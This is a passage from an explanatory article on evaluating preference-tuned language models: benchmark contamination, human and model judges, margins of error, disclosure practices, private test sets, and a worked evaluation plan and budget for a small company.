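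For English to Japanese, the neural metrics were more reliable than the word-matching metrics. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 passages per model. Their average rating of the smallest model's translations rose from 45.7 with one candidate to 62.2 with 1,024, which was higher than their rating of a model almost five times its size with one candidate. The word-matching metrics had ranked the larger model higher. Tan and colleagues needed people to read the translations because neither kind of metric was reliable in both languages.

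### New prompts and human graders

New prompts, like most of those in RewardBench 2, protect against copies that a search missed. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites a new set of school mathematics problems modeled on GSM8K, on which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13%.

Rewording old prompts takes less work but is much less effective. *CleanScore* (2026) deliberately trained models on benchmark items, then compared their scores on the original and reworded versions. The comparison missed between about half and all of the training's effect on scores, because training on an item also raises scores on its paraphrases.

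Even a new prompt may use a familiar template, or its answer may come from a public document in the training data. A policy with web access may also find the answer during the evaluation. To address familiar templates, Angulo and colleagues suggest choosing some harmless changes before scoring, such as different names and numbers, and reporting the scores with and without them.

People should then grade a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them. These graders won't always agree with each other. In AI2's test of instruction following, several people judged each pair of answers. They agreed with each other 67% of the time, and the automatic grading matched their judgments 69.4% of the time. A judge that matches people on 70% of such pairs may be about as good as another person. Human graders can also favor long, confident answers, as judges do, so on technical subjects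 they need enough expertise and time to check the facts.

The sample must be large enough to be useful. Han and colleagues had people compare images for 30 prompts. Without ties, a result near 50% on a sample that size has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### Opening the final suite

Before opening the final suite, the team should write down what it will run and how it will score the results. A log of each use, with the date, policy version and reason, shows readers how many attempts the reported score came from. Cruz and Aji recommend that developers commit to a single version before anyone reveals the test. They note that one company tried as many as 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing a model.

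Sometimes a team has to run the suite again because the scoring program had a bug. Cruz and Aji recommend that the team disclose the bug, fix it and rerun every model, including the ones whose scores looked right. A log can't record everything, however. Someone who remembers how the last project did on the suite may choose settings for the next one with those results in mind.

The suite also has to be large enough for the claim. For a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the 95% margin of error is about

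$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a win rate of 50%, that gives ±3.5 points with 805 prompts, the size of AlpacaEval 2.0, and ±5.7 with 300. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, the true win rate has to exceed 50% by more than the margin:

| Prompts | Margin of error at 50% | True win rate with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | about 64% |
| 300 | ±5.7 | about 58% |
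| 805 | ±3.5 | about 55% |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 | about 53% |

These margins assume that the prompts are independent. If a suite has five questions from each of 60 customers, and answers to the same customer's questions tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 questions carry less information than 300 from different customers. If the correlation between results for the same customer is 0.1, the margin grows from 5.7 to 6.7 points.

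The formula also leaves out variation between training runs. When AI2 fine-tuned its 70-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the random seed, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Repeated runs can measure this variation, which a larger suite can't reduce. The testing method in *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports a model's numbers only after repeated runs have shown how much they vary. A team that can do only one run should at least disclose that its results come from a single run.

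### What a paper should disclose

A paper should name the exact version of every dataset and of every model that wrote prompts, chose preferred answers, supplied rewards or graded the results. It should also give the rule for finding matches between training and evaluation data, how many matches were found and removed, how many versions the team tried, and how many times the team ran the final evaluation suite. Most of this fits in an appendix table.

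Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields: which parts of the test the score covers, how much effort the model could spend on its answers, what precautions were taken against contamination, and whether anyone checked the score on regenerated items. Effort matters in preference tuning because a policy that submits the best of 16 answers has an advantage over one that submits its first. Only 13% of the documents they audited reported effort. The form accepts "unknown" as an entry, so readers can at least tell when someone looked for the information but couldn't find it.

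Sometimes it is best to leave a result out and explain why. AI2 found TruthfulQA prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset, so its paper on the Tulu 2 models, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), omits TruthfulQA from comparisons that include any model trained on UltraFeedback.

Disclosure can also backfire. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang objects to flagging models with known contamination, as the RewardBench leaderboard does. Outsiders can find overlap only in data they can search, so only developers who publish their data risk a flag. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which buyers can't recognize a bad car and sellers of good ones eventually leave. Developers of fully open reward models might likewise give up if rivals with hidden data kept beating them.

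Wang would instead label every model as open-source, open-weight or closed, so that hiding the data also counts visibly against a model. The label is an improvement, but it doesn't separate clean data from contaminated data. Skywork's first dataset was public and overlapped with RewardBench, while a company with closed data may have removed every match. A leaderboard could add the result of any search for overlap to Wang's label, with separate entries for "matches found", "no matches found" and "nobody outside can check". Readers would have to treat the last entry as worse than a small, documented overlap, because developers would still have a reason to hide their data if readers treated it as clean.

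Wang also suggests judging reward models by using each one to train the same policy. This would test the models in their intended use but, as Wang says, it would take a lot of computing power.

### Private test sets and outside scrutiny

Wang also proposes keeping some benchmarks private. Developers can't train on prompts they have never seen, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking the prompts for wrong labels, ambiguous wording or a biased selection. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that other researchers can't reproduce the results. It adds that testing a commercial model still sends the questions to the company's servers, so they are private only if the company doesn't keep and use them.

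Some benchmarks keep only part of their material secret. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, withholds its live test items and publishes its methods, results and some examples. It doesn't replace the items over time, which leaves some risk of leaks. Half of the FACTS Grounding test set is public, so outsiders can examine that half and compare a model's scores on the public and private halves.

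*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, allows the same comparison between public and private parts. It reports that ability estimates from the two parts had a correlation of about 0.97 across 47 model configurations, and that no model did conspicuously better on the public part. The public part therefore seems to have been about as trustworthy as the private one. The comparison would reveal a single model that had trained on the public items, but it might miss an advantage that all the models shared.

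Setting test items aside works only if they are as difficult as the rest, so *Excess Separability* (2026) advises benchmark creators to choose a random fraction of the items when they build the test. It also recommends including a canary, a unique string that developers can search for in their training data. MATH and MMLU have none. A canary helps only when it stays with the items, and it is lost if someone copies a single question into a chat.

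Cruz and Aji propose keeping the test secret temporarily. The organizers seal the test and publish its hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. Developers then submit finished models, and the organizers run them all with the same software. After scoring, the organizers make everything public. People who write tasks may not enter a model in the same round.

Publishing the prompts after the evaluation resolves most of the conflict between secrecy and scrutiny, because outsiders can then check the test. Each new round needs a new test, but this is a small burden for a single paper because the team needs its final suite only once. The team can post a hash of the prompts before training, keep the prompts private until it has the results, and publish them with the paper if privacy and copyright allow. A leaderboard that runs for years needs a matched private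 part or a steady supply of new prompts.

### A plan for a small company

Suppose a software company has $5,000 to tune a small open model to answer support questions. It has 12,000 past questions from 1,500 customers, and it wants to show that the tuned model answers new customers' questions better than the original does.

The company splits the data by customer. It uses 8,000 questions from 1,000 customers for training. The development suite has 300 questions from another 100 customers, three from each, and the final suite has 800 questions from the remaining 400 customers, two from each. The company then removes any training question that closely matches one in either suite. None of the questions has ever been public, so the final suite doesn't need newly written ones. However, the original model may have been trained on the public help pages that answer them.

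The company uses judges from three model families. The first applies a rubric to choose the better of two answers to each training question. The second compares versions during development. The third grades only the final suite, without access to the rubric. The company gives each judge every pair of answers in both orders, so that any bias toward the first answer cancels out.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
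|---|---|---|
| Listing sources, splitting and searching | 3 days at $400 | $1,200 |
| Choosing preferred answers for training | 16,000 judge calls at $0.01 | $160 |
| Training during development | 10 runs at $150 | $1,500 |
| Judging during development | 6,000 calls at $0.02 | $120 |
| Final training | 3 runs at $150 | $450 |
| Final judging | 4,800 calls at $0.02 | $96 |
| Human grading | 20 hours at $40 | $800 |
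| Total | | $4,326 |

The remaining $674 can pay for a third person to settle disagreements between graders. If money runs short, the company should cut development runs before it cuts human grading.

After ten development runs, the company picks the version with the highest score. It shouldn't report that score, because on 300 questions the best of ten equally good versions could score about four points too high by chance. Instead, it trains the chosen version three times with different random seeds and runs each once on the final suite. Two support workers then grade 200 random pairs of answers.

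Suppose the third judge prefers the tuned model's answers 58% of the time, averaged over the three runs. The margin of error is about 3.6 points, after accounting for each customer contributing two questions. The support workers prefer the tuned model's answers 55% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The company also runs the training judge on the final suite, and it prefers the tuned model's answers 71% of the time.

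The company should report 58% as its main result and include the other two figures. The workers preferred the tuned model 55% of the time, which is consistent with the judge's verdict but wouldn't be enough alone to establish an improvement. If they had preferred it only 42% of the time, the company would have to read the answers on which they and the judge disagreed before claiming anything. Even a good result supports only the claim that the tuned model is better at answering questions from the company's own customers.

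### Questions for a reviewer

- Did any model that wrote, filtered or labeled the training data also grade the final result?
- Did the team hold out whole customers, sources or categories, or only random rows?
- Does the paper claim more than that split can test?
- Did the search for matching prompts include the reward model's training data?
- How many versions did the team run on the suite it reports?
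- Does the improvement hold up with a judge from another family that doesn't use the training rubric?
- Does the headline average include the measure that the training targeted?
- Is the gain larger than the variation from both the choice of prompts and repeated training runs?
- If the paper reports no overlap, who looked for it, and in which data?
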